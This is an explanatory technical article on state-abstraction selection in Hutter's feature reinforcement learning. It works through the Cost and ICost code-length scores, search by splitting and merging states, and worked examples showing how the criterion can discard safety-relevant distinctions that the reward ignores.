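# State-abstraction selection in feature reinforcement learning and the loss of safety-relevant distinctions

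## Histories, states and what an agent chooses to remember

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent needs some notion of what situation it is in before it can learn what to do there. In most of the field, a human designer supplies a fixed list of possible situations, or states. In feature reinforcement learning, a branch of the field, the agent works out its own list by selecting which differences between its past experiences to record and which to drop. Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, introduced the method in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) and developed it at length in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009). He called it ΦMDP, where Φ (phi) is the rule that turns experiences into states and MDP stands for Markov decision process, the kind of model that the states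 should form.

The selection matters for safety because an agent can respond only to differences that its states preserve. If a cleaning robot's states do not record whether somebody is asleep in the room, the robot will vacuum the same way in both cases, however well it has learned everything else.

### Why no history ever repeats

Agent and environment interact in steps. At step t the environment supplies an observation oₜ (a camera image, say) and a reward rₜ, and the agent replies with an action aₜ, such as a limb movement. Then the next step begins. Rewards can be scarce: a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Everything that has passed between the two sides up to step t is the history:

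hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ … oₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁oₜrₜ

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and in principle it could base each action on the whole of this record. But the record grows at every step, so the agent never meets the same history twice. The ordinary way to learn what tends to follow a situation is to count how often it came up and what came next. As Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, this doesn't work if every situation comes up only once.

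Restarting a task many times does not help much. Histories can then recur, but each one typically turns up too rarely for accurate statistics, as *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out for episodic tasks. With only two possible observations, two rewards and two actions, there are already 4 × 8⁹ different ten-step histories, or about 537 million.

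### Feature maps

So the agent has to treat some histories as the same. A feature map Φ does this by assigning each history h to one of a small number of states, s = Φ(h). Histories that share a state form a block, and each history belongs to exactly one block, so the blocks partition the set of histories. Conversely, any partition of the histories into finitely many blocks defines a feature map, apart from the names of the states. Choosing Φ therefore means choosing which differences between histories to discard.

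*Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) gives the example of a kitchen robot that has gone through every cabinet since the morning and whose state is the shopping list. The list records what is missing, but not the order in which the robot opened the cabinets or, unless it has room for such things, that one of them smelled of gas.

A short summary of the history is often enough. Hutter's examples include chess against an opponent with a fixed way of playing, where the current board is enough, and moving bodies in classical physics, where their positions at two successive moments are enough. At the other extreme, the map Φ(h) = h keeps the whole history and is always sufficient, but its states never recur.

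Forgetting can even make learning possible. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) analyse a version of the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. The agent can't see its position, only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal or farther away. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to reach the goal in near-optimal time from any distance. More generally, they argue that an agent that has learned for a finite time can act near-optimally after every possible history only if its set of abstract states is finite.

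An abstract state in this sense belongs to the agent, but it is easily confused with the state of the world. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one symbol for the agent's internal state and another for the environment's state, and notes that writers often merge the two for simplicity. Separating them is essential for safety, because a broken vase stays broken even if the agent's state doesn't reflect it.

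Once two histories share a state, further training cannot teach the agent to treat them differently. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measured the resulting loss in a related setting. Their controller decides whether a small language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller receives the policy in force and two on/off features taken from the model's internal activity. In one pair of cases, both features were off for both requests, although the first concerned an accessible meeting and a referral and the second concerned fabricated supporting documents. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, built from human ratings, helping with the first and refusing the second gives an average loss of 0.05. A controller that cannot tell them apart does best by refusing both, with an average loss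 of 0.3125. Li and Shen chose this pair to illustrate the effect, but across 96 cases from policy areas held out of the fitting, the best possible controller with two such features still lost about 0.11 more than one with full information.

### Markov states and the value of an action

The classical test for a grouping of histories into states is the Markov property, which holds when the current state and action predict what comes next as well as the whole history would. A thermometer reading of 60 degrees is not a Markov state for a kettle, since the water may be heating up or cooling down. Two successive readings come much closer because they show which way the temperature is changing.

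A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that has this property by definition. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the rewards for each transition. In his 2014 paper, Hutter states that a feature map produces an MDP exactly when, for every action, any two histories in the same block give the same probabilities for the next state and reward.

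This condition covers the next state, not the next observation. The agent can have a perfect MDP even if it cannot predict what its camera will show, provided the unpredictable part affects neither its later states nor its rewards. The agent can therefore leave a great deal out of its state, which may include details that matter to somebody.

Given an MDP, the agent can calculate what each action is worth. It first needs a way to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% as much. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after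 the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, R(s,a,s′) is the expected reward for that transition, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Standard algorithms solve this equation quickly when the number of states is small. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q.

Hutter also proved that if Φ produces an exact MDP, the Q-value of an action in a state equals the optimal value of that action after every history that Φ maps to that state. The agent therefore loses no reward by forgetting the rest of the history. The theorem covers only the loss of reward, so it gives no guarantee about anything the reward leaves out.

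### Code length as a measure of prediction

Hutter compared feature maps on a single scale, taken from information theory, for how well a model predicts. An event that a model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down, so more likely events get shorter codes.

Better predictions allow shorter codes, as a record of coin flips shows. Each flip of a fair coin takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit to record, so 100 flips take 100 bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a head takes only 0.15 bits and a tail takes 3.32. The average, called the coin's entropy, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per flip, so a typical record of 100 flips shrinks to about 47 bits. Nobody can compress the record further without knowing more about the coin, and someone who mistook the coin for a fair one would need the full 100 bits.

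Bits measure how surprising an event is, regardless of its importance. Each flip of a fair coin takes a full bit to encode, even if nobody cares how it lands. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance per step takes about ten bits to encode when it happens, but this averages only about a hundredth of a bit per step.

### What Hutter wanted to automate

By 2009 researchers had good algorithms for small MDPs, but real problems do not usually come as small MDPs. Designers had to extract the right states from raw observations, which Hutter described as an art that takes considerable effort. It also takes foresight, because someone sending a robot with a camera into an unknown environment can imagine which image features might be useful but cannot know which ones will be. The primary goal of Hutter's paper was to automate the extraction of states.

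To choose a map from histories to states, the agent needs a formal criterion that it can evaluate using only its past experience and perhaps some general background knowledge. Hutter proposed scoring each candidate map by the number of bits needed to encode the states and rewards it produces, plus a penalty for complicated maps, and picking the map with the lowest score. He expected this map to keep "all and only relevant information for predicting rewards". *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014), a review of the first five years, notes that searching all computable maps is intractable, so the designer still decides which class of maps to search. If no map in that class can express a distinction, the selected map can't preserve it.

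Hutter defines "relevant" by two conditions. The future must be predictable from the current state and action alone, and the later states must encode the relevant part of that future. This is circular by itself, because the definition uses the word it defines. A map with a single state would perfectly satisfy the first condition as far as states go, since the next state is always the same. Hutter breaks the circle by stipulating that rewards are always relevant, because the agent's goal is to maximise them, and that the map may not alter them. Other information is relevant only if it helps to predict rewards, directly or through later states.

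Hutter recognized that relevance depends on the task, and gave a robot with a camera as a cautionary example. The robot cannot predict its next image pixel by pixel, and an approximate prediction is enough, but the accuracy it needs varies. Small details of the image do not matter when driving a car, but they do when buying a painting, since an original and a copy may look nearly alike and sell for very different prices. Only a map that loses no information could serve every purpose, and it would defeat the point of using a map, which is to discard unneeded detail.

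The details matter in this example because of the price. Suppose instead that the robot is rewarded for the number of paintings it brings home. The brushwork is then as irrelevant to the reward as the nuances of the road, and a map that drops it is good by Hutter's definition, although the owner may still care very much whether the paintings are genuine.

### Distinctions that people care about

A safety-relevant distinction is a difference between histories that people care about, whether or not the reward reflects it. One example is whether the vase in the hall is intact or broken, and another could be whether a painting is genuine. Hutter wrote in 2008, "Ultimately we do not care about the observations but the rewards". This is true of an agent by construction, but it is true of the people around the agent only if the reward captures everything they care about. The reward can relate to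 a safety-relevant distinction in three ways.

If the reward depends on whether a vase is broken, knowing the vase's condition improves the prediction of future rewards even when the agent already has all the other features it could record. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that must move a box and whose shortest path runs through a vase. If the designer deducts a point for breaking the vase, the robot can still lose that point while the vase is intact but not after breaking it, so the two histories differ in possible future rewards. Each such penalty covers only one kind of disruption, however, and the same paper expresses doubt that anyone can identify and penalise them all.

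The reward may be merely correlated with the distinction. In this case the vase helps to predict rewards, but only through something else that the agent could record instead. For example, shards on the floor might slow the robot's wheels and delay its deliveries. An agent that records wheel drag can then predict its rewards just as well without recording the vase. Correlation can still be enough for an agent to use safety information that it is given. In a toy experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), the agent earned reward only at a goal, and the experimenters added to its state a reading of how safe its position was. The agent learned that low readings went with low reward and found its way to the goal. Without the reading, it stayed safe by moving back and forth between two or three states near the start, and it did not reach the goal consistently. But that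 agent did not choose its own state. When an agent does, a feature that matters only through its correlation with reward has to compete with every other feature that carries the same information.

The reward may also ignore the distinction altogether, so that histories on either side of it lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does. The vase is an example if the robot is rewarded only for moving the box and the shards get in nobody's way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a test of this kind, modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which the reward concerns only reaching a goal. It doesn't depend on whether the agent has pushed a box somewhere from which nobody can retrieve it.

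The theory of feature maps mostly sets this last case aside, and Majeed (2021) is unusually open about doing so in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised. The thesis adopts the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that some reward function exists whose optimisation yields the behaviour people want. Majeed's example is a robot that cleans a room. Ideally the robot should get no reward if it damaged things along the way, but if the people giving the reward cannot tell two clean rooms apart, Majeed sees no reason for them to score the two differently. The thesis leaves the problem of aligning rewards with human values to other research. This is a fair limit for a thesis on scalability, but it means that the guarantees do not protect distinctions that the people giving the reward failed to notice.

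The assumption also appears outside theoretical work. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts an engineering method of hazard analysis to reinforcement learning, says that agents in such systems discover the relevant features of their state without manual engineering, and that the reward function implicitly defines every objective, including safety. Together, these traits mean that the reward determines both what the agent aims for and what it can tell apart. A designer who defined the states by hand could include whether a vase is intact or broken, even if no reward depended on it. Hutter's method takes that choice away from the designer, which raises the question of whether a criterion built to predict rewards will keep the distinctions that people care about.

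## Scoring a candidate feature map by code length

Hutter's score is a sum of bits, so you can tell by arithmetic, and in small cases by hand, whether a map that preserves some distinction beats one that drops it.

### Coding a sequence with unknown frequencies

The biased coin in the previous section landed heads nine times in ten, and a record of 100 flips could be compressed to about 47 bits. That figure assumes the decoder already knows the bias. An agent does not know it, so it must estimate the frequencies from the record and include the estimates in the code, because the rest cannot be decoded without them.

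For a sequence of n entries, each with one of m possible values, Hutter uses the code length

CL(n) = n × H + ((m − 1)/2) × log n

H is the entropy of the observed frequencies and the logarithm is to base 2. The first term covers the entries, at an average of H bits each. The second covers the frequencies. Only m − 1 of the m frequencies need to be written down, because they add up to 1. The data determine each frequency only to within about 1/√n, so there is no point in recording it more precisely. That leaves roughly √n possible values, and specifying one takes log √n = ½ log n bits.

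With 90 heads and 10 tails, the first term is 46.9 bits and the second is 3.3, for a total of 50.2. Not knowing the bias in advance therefore adds a little over three bits. With 50 heads and 50 tails, the total is 103.3 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits needed to record each flip individually.

Hutter lists three other ways to build such a code and notes that all four lengths agree up to a constant that does not grow with n. One of them first encodes the number of tails, which takes log 100 = 6.6 bits, and then specifies which of the 17.3 trillion sequences with ten tails occurred, which takes another 44.0 bits. The total is 50.6 bits, within half a bit of the formula.

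### From transition counts to a score

To score a map Φ, the agent applies it to its whole history. At each step t, the map turns the history so far into a state sₜ. The result is a sequence of states, actions and rewards that no longer contains the observations.

The agent then encodes the states as though they came from an MDP. Take one state s and one action a, and list the states that followed each time the agent took a in s. In an MDP these entries are independent draws with fixed probabilities, like repeated flips of one coin, so the formula for CL applies to the list. Adding up the lists for all pairs of state and action gives the state code:

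CL(states | actions) = Σ [n(s,a) × H(s,a) + ((|S| − 1)/2) × log n(s,a)]

Here n(s,a) is the length of the list, H(s,a) is the entropy of the frequencies in it, and |S| is the number of states. The reward code works in the same way, with one list of rewards for each combination of state, action and next state:

CL(rewards | states, actions) = Σ [n(s,a,s′) × H(s,a,s′) + ((|R| − 1)/2) × log n(s,a,s′)]

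|R| is the number of possible rewards, which Hutter assumes to be small. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, write out both sums in this form.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, "clean" and "dirty", and has vacuumed 16 times in a dirty room. The room became clean 12 times and stayed dirty four times. The entropy of a 12-to-4 split is 0.81 bits per entry, so the list of resulting states takes 13.0 bits for its entries and ½ log 16 = 2 bits for its one free frequency. The robot always got a reward of 1 when the room became clean and 0 when it didn't, so the two reward lists, one for each outcome, are constant. They have zero entropy and take 1.8 and 1 bits for their frequencies. The other state-action pairs contribute in the same way.

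The complete score is

Cost(Φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

The last term penalizes complicated maps. It can be as simple as the length of a code for the map's position in a numbered list, which is about ten bits for the thousandth map. The penalty mostly serves to break ties between maps that agree on everything that has happened so far but differ on longer histories. Hutter allows the designer to leave it out if the search covers only a small class of fairly simple maps, and the 2008 version of the score did not include it. The actions are not coded because the agent chooses them.

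Specialists still describe the criterion this way. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as ranking candidate maps by how well an MDP can model the sequence each map produces while still predicting the rewards. The best map usually gives only an approximate MDP. Hutter's code is optimal only for exact MDPs, but it remains a good code for approximate ones.

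### One state, or one state per history

Each half of the sum penalizes a different mistake. If the map has only one state, the state code has length zero, because the next state is always the same. But the reward code can then depend only on the action, so it can't use any pattern that depends on the past, and the rewards take many bits to encode.

Finer maps usually make the rewards easier to predict, but they need more parameters. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S| × |A| × (|S| − 1) free transition frequencies, so a map with 100 states and four actions has 39,600. Each frequency lengthens the code by about half the logarithm of the number of visits to its state-action pair. According to Hutter, the main purpose of this penalty is to help the agent generalise to new experience, and saving computation is secondary.

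When every history is its own state, no state ever repeats and, in Hutter's words, "the frequency-based coding breaks down". Each list then holds a single entry, so its entropy and log n are both zero, and the formula gives the most detailed map a code length of zero bits. A real code would still have to specify the entry. Hutter's sequential version of the code, which predicts each entry from the earlier ones in its list, starts by giving all m values equal probability and so uses log m bits for the first entry. With 1,024 states that never repeat and four possible rewards, this comes to 10 bits for the state and 2 for the reward at each step, or 12,288 bits for 1,024 steps. The short formula is therefore suitable only for maps whose states recur often.

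### The two-bit example

Hutter illustrates the trade-off with an environment where the agent has no decisions to make. At each step it observes a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate maps keep only the last k flips. Hutter leaves out CL(Φ) and simplifies the reward code by letting the reward depend only on the state just reached, so there is one reward list per state.

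The following figures are for n = 1,024 steps, where log n = 10, and suppose that the flips come out exactly even.

| Flips kept | States | State code | Reward code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,063 | 2,063 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,033 | 1,051 | 2,084 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,072 | 48 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,220 | 84 | 1,304 |

If the map keeps no flips, all 1,024 rewards form one list in which the four values are equally common. Coding the rewards takes 2 bits each, or 2,048 bits, and coding the three free frequencies takes another 3/2 × 10 = 15 bits.

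The one-flip map has two states with 512 visits each, and log 512 = 9. From either state, both states are equally likely to come next, so the state code takes 1,024 bits for the entries and 2 × ½ × 9 = 9 bits for the frequencies. The current flip narrows the reward to two values, so each reward takes 1 bit, and the reward frequencies add 2 × 3/2 × 9 = 27 bits.

With two flips there are four states with 256 visits each, and log 256 = 8. Only two states can follow each state, so the entries again take 1,024 bits, and the frequencies take 4 × 3/2 × 8 = 48 bits. The state now determines the reward, so the reward entries take 0 bits and their frequencies take another 48.

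The three-flip map has eight states with 128 visits each, and log 128 = 7. The entries still take 1,024 bits, but the frequencies take 8 × 7/2 × 7 = 196 bits for the states and 8 × 3/2 × 7 = 84 for the rewards. The additional parameters don't shorten the code for the entries because the third flip adds no predictive information.

The two-flip map has the lowest score, as it should, because successive rewards overlap. The current flip in one reward is the previous flip in the next, so each step adds only one new bit. The empty map treats every reward as a fresh draw from four values and uses two bits per step. The one-flip map predicts rewards much better than the empty map, coding them in 1,051 bits instead of 2,063, but its total score is worse because its states take another 1,033 bits.

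The empty map uses an extra bit at every step, so its excess code length over the two-flip map grows in proportion to n, while the three-flip map's excess grows only with the logarithm of n. After 1,048,576 steps, the empty map's code is more than a million bits longer than the two-flip map's, and the three-flip map's is only 464 bits longer. With very little data, the empty map can have a shorter code than the two-flip map. After 16 steps, the same formulas give 38 bits for the empty map and 40 for the two-flip map.

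The result also depends on seemingly minor coding choices. Under the full reward code, which has one list for each pair of successive states, the one-flip map has the lowest score, at 1,081 bits against 1,156 for the two-flip map. This is reasonable because the states before and after a step together contain both flips, so putting both into one state gains nothing. Hutter says a larger example of the same kind would make his point under the full code.

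The code length also depends on how transitions that never occur are handled. The figures in the table include bits for every conceivable transition, even impossible ones. The general formula in the 2008 paper counts only the outcomes that did occur, and applying it here lowers the two-flip map to 1,040 bits and the three-flip map to 1,052. The two-flip map is still shorter, but the penalty for storing an unneeded flip falls from 184 bits to 12. Hutter's later compromise uses one bit per possible outcome to mark whether it occurred, and gives 1,072 bits for the two-flip map and 1,148 for the three-flip map.

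### Why Cost is not an ordinary description length

The score resembles the one used in the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a standard method in statistics. MDL selects the model that minimizes the total bits needed to encode the model and then the data using that model. All candidates must encode the same data, so their totals are comparable, and anyone who has the code can recover the data.

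Hutter points out that Cost doesn't fit this description. The states are constructions of the map rather than data, and a different map produces a different sequence to encode. The observations, which are most of the data, are not coded, so nobody could recover the history from the bits that Cost counts. In strict coding terms, the penalty CL(Φ) is redundant, because a decoder can read off the states and rewards without knowing the map. Hutter concludes that the whole expression is better regarded as a code for the rewards, with the states as a means to that end. He describes the score as strongly motivated by MDL but outside MDL's normal use.

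So the usual justification of MDL does not carry over automatically. The score also has no term for how well the states describe what the agent saw, so a map can discard any part of the camera image without a direct penalty.

### ICost, a code for the rewards alone

If only the rewards matter, the bits used to encode the states distort the score. Hutter expected these bits to penalise maps with many states too heavily, and in the same paper he derived a second score, ICost, that leaves them out.

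The derivation starts from the probabilities of an MDP. Given the actions, the probability of a particular sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities T along it. Given those states, the probability of the rewards is the product of the reward probabilities R. Multiplying the two gives the probability that this state sequence and these rewards occur together. Summing over every possible state sequence then leaves the probability of the rewards alone:

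P(rewards | actions) = Σ over all state sequences of Π T(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) × R(rₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁,sₜ)

There are far too many sequences to add up one by one: with four states and 1,024 steps there are 4¹⁰²⁴. But the sum is equivalent to a chain of matrix products. For each action and reward, let U be the table whose entry for the move from s to s′ is T × R. Multiplying the tables for the actions and rewards that actually occurred, in order, gives the same result in about m²n operations for m states, or roughly 16,000 here. The score is then

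ICost(Φ) = −log P(rewards | actions) + ½ M log n + CL(Φ)

where M is the number of free parameters in U. Hutter's general count is m(m − 1) × |A| × (|R| − 1), which he says can and should be made smaller in practice, for example by counting only the transitions that occur.

To compute ICost, the agent first uses the observations to work out its states, counts the transitions and rewards, and estimates U from the counts. It then sets the actual state sequence aside and computes the probability of the rewards under the estimated U, whatever the states may have been. Hutter notes that this probability ignores the observations completely, and that the map enters "only and crucially" through the estimate. ICost thus measures whether the map led to a good statistical model of the reward sequence, not how much better the agent could predict the next reward by using its current observation.

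In the coin example, the change makes no difference if the parameters take the same number of bits as before. The rewards determine the flips, so only one state sequence is compatible with them and the sum has a single term. The change matters when states vary without affecting the reward. Suppose the reward is always 0 and a map records whether a randomly flickering lamp is on. Under Cost, the lamp adds about one bit per step, or 1,033 bits after 1,024 steps. Under ICost, the rewards have probability 1 however the lamp behaves, so they take no bits. The parameters still take some bits, but far fewer than the lamp adds under Cost.

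Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, restate ICost as a forecasting problem. The rewards are the sequence to predict, and the observations and actions are side information used only to help estimate the model. They too note that the original score penalises large numbers of states more heavily than ICost does. They warn that it may select fewer states than desired when a map allows different histories to produce the same state sequence.

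The agent chooses its actions by sums of future rewards, so Hutter considered going further and encoding only those sums, or encoding the rewards approximately. He rejected both options because the learning algorithms he planned to use need the exact individual rewards.

### Searching by splitting and merging states

The score only ranks candidate maps, so the agent still has to search for good ones. Hutter considered it a major gain that this search is an ordinary optimisation problem, in which the agent can compare any number of maps on the history it already has without taking new actions.

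The smallest changes to a map are splitting one block of histories into two and merging two blocks into one. Hutter illustrates this with context trees, in which each state is a string of the most recent observations and some strings are longer than others. With observations 0 and 1, for example, the states could be 0, 01, 011 and 111, so the agent looks further back only if the last observation was 1. Splitting a state adds one earlier observation, so 01 becomes 001 and 101, and merging those two restores 01.

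The search picks a state at random, proposes a split or a merge with equal probability, and compares the scores. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and with probability 2⁻ᵈ it accepts one that raises the score by d bits. It therefore accepts a one-bit increase half the time and a ten-bit increase about once in a thousand times. Accepting some increases lets the search escape from a map that is better than its neighbours but may not be the best overall.

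This offers limited protection, as the coin example shows. From the map with one state, the only possible move is to the one-flip map, whose score is 21 bits higher. At n = 1,024 the search accepts that move about once in 2.1 million attempts, even though the next split would lower the score to about 1,600 bits and the one after that to 1,120. A search that adds distinctions one at a time may never find two that lower the score only when combined.

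Nguyen and colleagues built a stronger search for trees that branch on both observations and actions. The number of such trees grows very quickly with depth. By their formula, two possible observations and two possible actions allow about 210 billion trees that use at most the last three observations and three actions. They used parallel tempering, running ten searches at once that accepted bad moves at different rates and exchanged trees with each other. Searches that accepted more bad moves explored more widely, and the rest refined the trees they had. The researchers also weighted the two code lengths unequally to emphasize the rewards.

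Three of their rules affect which distinctions can enter the state. They allow only trees in which the current state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next state, so one split can force several others. A split that lowers the score stays for the rest of the search, to protect memory that has proved useful. The search cannot split a state that has not occurred in the history, so it refines only situations the agent has already been in.

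### The agent loop

Hutter combined the pieces into a complete agent. It starts with a single state and an empty history, and repeats the following cycle:

1. While it waits for the next observation and reward, it proposes a split or a merge. It keeps one map that wanders through the search and another that is the best so far, and replaces the best one whenever the wandering map has a lower score.
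2. It adds the new observation and reward to its history and uses the best map to compute its current state.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities and expected rewards by counting how often each transition and reward occurred, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
4. It solves the Bellman equation for this estimated MDP and takes the action with the highest value.

Hutter suggests a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/n after n steps, which makes the agent more far-sighted as it gathers experience. After 1,000 steps, γ is 0.999.

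The agent keeps its full history because it needs the raw record to score new maps. As long as that record survives, a later map can restore a lost distinction by separating histories that an earlier map merged, and the agent can then recount all its experience under the new states. But the search will normally undo the separation unless it lowers the score.

The version by Nguyen and colleagues works in larger batches. Their agent takes 5,000 random actions, searches for a good map, computes action values for the resulting MDP, and then improves those values through trial and error. The designer can repeat the cycle with the longer history, but Nguyen and colleagues ran it only once in their experiments. With a single cycle, the choice of states depends entirely on what happened during the random actions, and any danger the agent didn't encounter during them is missing from that history.

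### States made of several features

So far each state has been a single label. This is wasteful in a large environment, since ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 states and over a million transition parameters for each action. *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008) extended the method to states that are lists of features. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) records which features at one step influence which features at the next. If each of the ten features depends on at most three others, 80 parameters per action are enough. An additional feature then adds only a few parameters, whereas without this structure it doubles the number of states and roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

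The extended method, ΦDBN, scores the map and the network together, again by adding the code lengths of the features and the rewards. The reward code models the total reward as a sum of contributions, one from each feature, and the agent fits these contributions to its experience by least squares.

Hutter's example is a robot that cleans two rooms, each of which gets dirty again after three days. Each clean room earns a reward of 1, and moving or vacuuming reduces the reward by 1. The robot can't see the room it is not in, so its state must record its position and how long ago it cleaned each room, rather than just whether each room is clean. With four possible values for each room (zero to three days) and two possible positions for the robot, there are 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 states.

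The extension makes the search harder, because every candidate map now needs its own network. In the 2014 review, Hutter and two colleagues note that finding the best network for a given map is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, although restricting the network can help.

### Whether this is the right criterion

Hutter expects the lowest-scoring map to keep exactly what is relevant to the rewards. He bases this on the argument from the two extremes and the coin example, neither of which is a proof. He ends both the 2008 and the 2009 version by calling it a major open problem whether minimising ICost is the right criterion at all.

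Hutter and two coauthors raised a more specific doubt in their 2014 review. They wrote that the original score "can be led astray" because it must also predict features irrelevant to the value of actions, which can make the map much larger than necessary. This was one reason for developing an alternative that scores maps by how well they represent those values.

In his paper on dynamic Bayesian networks, Hutter also says that a more fully Bayesian criterion would be desirable. It would assign a probability to the whole history under each map, whereas the existing score assigns probabilities only to the rewards and to the states the map produces. Under the fuller criterion, a map could score better by helping to predict the observations, including those that do not affect the reward.

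## Working out which distinctions the score drops

Cost is an exact formula, so we can calculate whether it keeps or drops a particular distinction. Suppose a map has state s and does not yet record a variable z, such as whether somebody is in the room. Cost keeps z if adding it to the state shortens the total code, and drops it otherwise. Hutter gives no general test for this, but one follows from his code lengths in a few lines, and the examples below apply it. In *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, a doctoral thesis from the Australian National University, Nguyen already examined the original cost functions on a variety of toy examples and found some issues.

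### The price of a variable and what it saves

Here s, z and a are the current state, variable and action, and s′, z′ and r′ are the state, variable and reward one step later. H(x|y) is the average number of bits it takes to encode x for someone who already knows y. The mutual information I(x; z|y) = H(x|y) − H(x|y,z) is the number of those bits saved by also knowing z.

Without z, each step takes H(s′|s,a) bits for the next state and H(r′|s,a,s′) bits for the reward. Encoding two things one after the other takes as many bits as encoding them together, so the sum is

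H(s′,r′|s,a)

With z in the state, the code can use z to predict the next state and reward, but it must also cover z′:

H(s′,r′|s,z,a) + H(z′|s,z,a,s′,r′)

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the effect of adding z:

change per step = H(z′|s,z,a,s′,r′) − I(s′,r′; z|s,a)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the next value of z once everything else about the step is known. The second is the number of bits by which the current value of z shortens the code for the next state and reward. In the long run, Cost keeps z if the second term is larger than the first. Both terms are averages over the actions the agent took, so whether Cost keeps a variable can depend on the agent's history.

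The two-bit example from the previous section, where the reward is twice the previous coin flip plus the current one, provides a check. Suppose the map starts empty and z is the current flip. Encoding z takes no extra bits once the next reward is known, because that reward reveals the next flip. Knowing z saves one bit per step, because it narrows the next reward from four values to two. Over 1,024 steps this saves 1,024 bits, and the extra frequencies take 42, so the score should fall from 2,063 to 1,081, which matches the figure for the one-flip map under the full reward code. Adding the previous flip as well takes no extra bits per step and saves none, so only the extra frequencies change the score. They add 75 bits and bring it to 1,156, which also matches the earlier figure.

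The score penalizes every new variable for the frequencies it adds, each of which takes about ½ log n bits. A yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, which quadruples the number of reward frequencies under the full code and at least quadruples the number of transition frequencies. A variable that needs 100 extra frequencies and otherwise saves a net 0.01 bits per step therefore lowers the score only after about 82,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues note that this penalty is often big in practice, and they multiply it by a small factor so that a good map can be selected with limited data.

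Hutter mentions a similar threshold for dynamic Bayesian networks, where the agent must decide whether one yes-or-no feature should count as an influence on another. It could add the link if the mutual information between them exceeds (log n)/2n, which is about 0.005 bits after 1,024 steps and 0.00001 after a million. This threshold is easier to meet than the one for adding a feature to the state, because both features already belong to the state and the threshold includes no penalty for adding them.

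If coding z takes as many bits as it saves, the only difference left is the bits needed to code the frequencies, so minimizing Cost drops z however much data the agent collects. If z has no bearing on the rewards or on the rest of the state, it saves no bits. At best, such a variable adds nothing to the code, and the penalty for complicated maps still counts against it.

### A person in the room

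Suppose each observation in the two-bit example also shows whether a person is in the room, which is decided by another fair coin flip that doesn't affect the first coin or the reward. Recording this in the state takes one more bit per step and saves no bits elsewhere.

The map that keeps two flips scores 1,120 bits at n = 1,024 under Hutter's simplified reward code for this example. Adding the person to the map gives eight states with 128 visits each, and log 128 = 7. Each state is followed by one of four equally likely states, so the state entries take 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 bits. The transition frequencies take 8 × 7/2 × 7 = 196 bits and the reward frequencies take 8 × 3/2 × 7 = 84, for a total of 2,328 bits.

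This is worse than 1,120 bits, and also worse than the 2,063 bits of the map that ignores every observation and treats the rewards as random. That map has a lower Cost than the detailed map, even though the detailed map determines every reward exactly and also records the person. More data does not help, since both totals grow by two bits per step and the detailed map has more frequencies.

This matters when the candidate maps can't separate the person from the coin. In Hutter's context trees, also called suffix trees, each split adds a whole earlier observation, so any tree with at least one split has the latest observation in its state, including the person. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) point out in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* that the observations can be recovered from the states of such a tree, so Cost amounts to a penalised code for the observations themselves.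 They add that in domains with many possible observations, such a criterion may lead to an unnecessarily large state space and very slow learning.

In the example, every tree with a split needs two bits per step to code the observations, and the empty tree needs two bits per step to code the rewards. At n = 1,024, the score is 3,168 for a tree that keeps the latest observation, 2,912 for one that keeps the latest two, and still 2,063 for the empty tree. So an irrelevant, unpredictable detail in the observation leads Cost to favor a map that discards the coin flips that determine the reward. In their 2014 review, Hutter and two colleagues worried about the opposite error, that having to predict irrelevant features would make maps too large. Which error occurs depends on whether a smaller map is available to the agent. Ruling out the empty tree guarantees that the latest observation stays in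 the state, but not that the agent remembers who was in the room a moment earlier.

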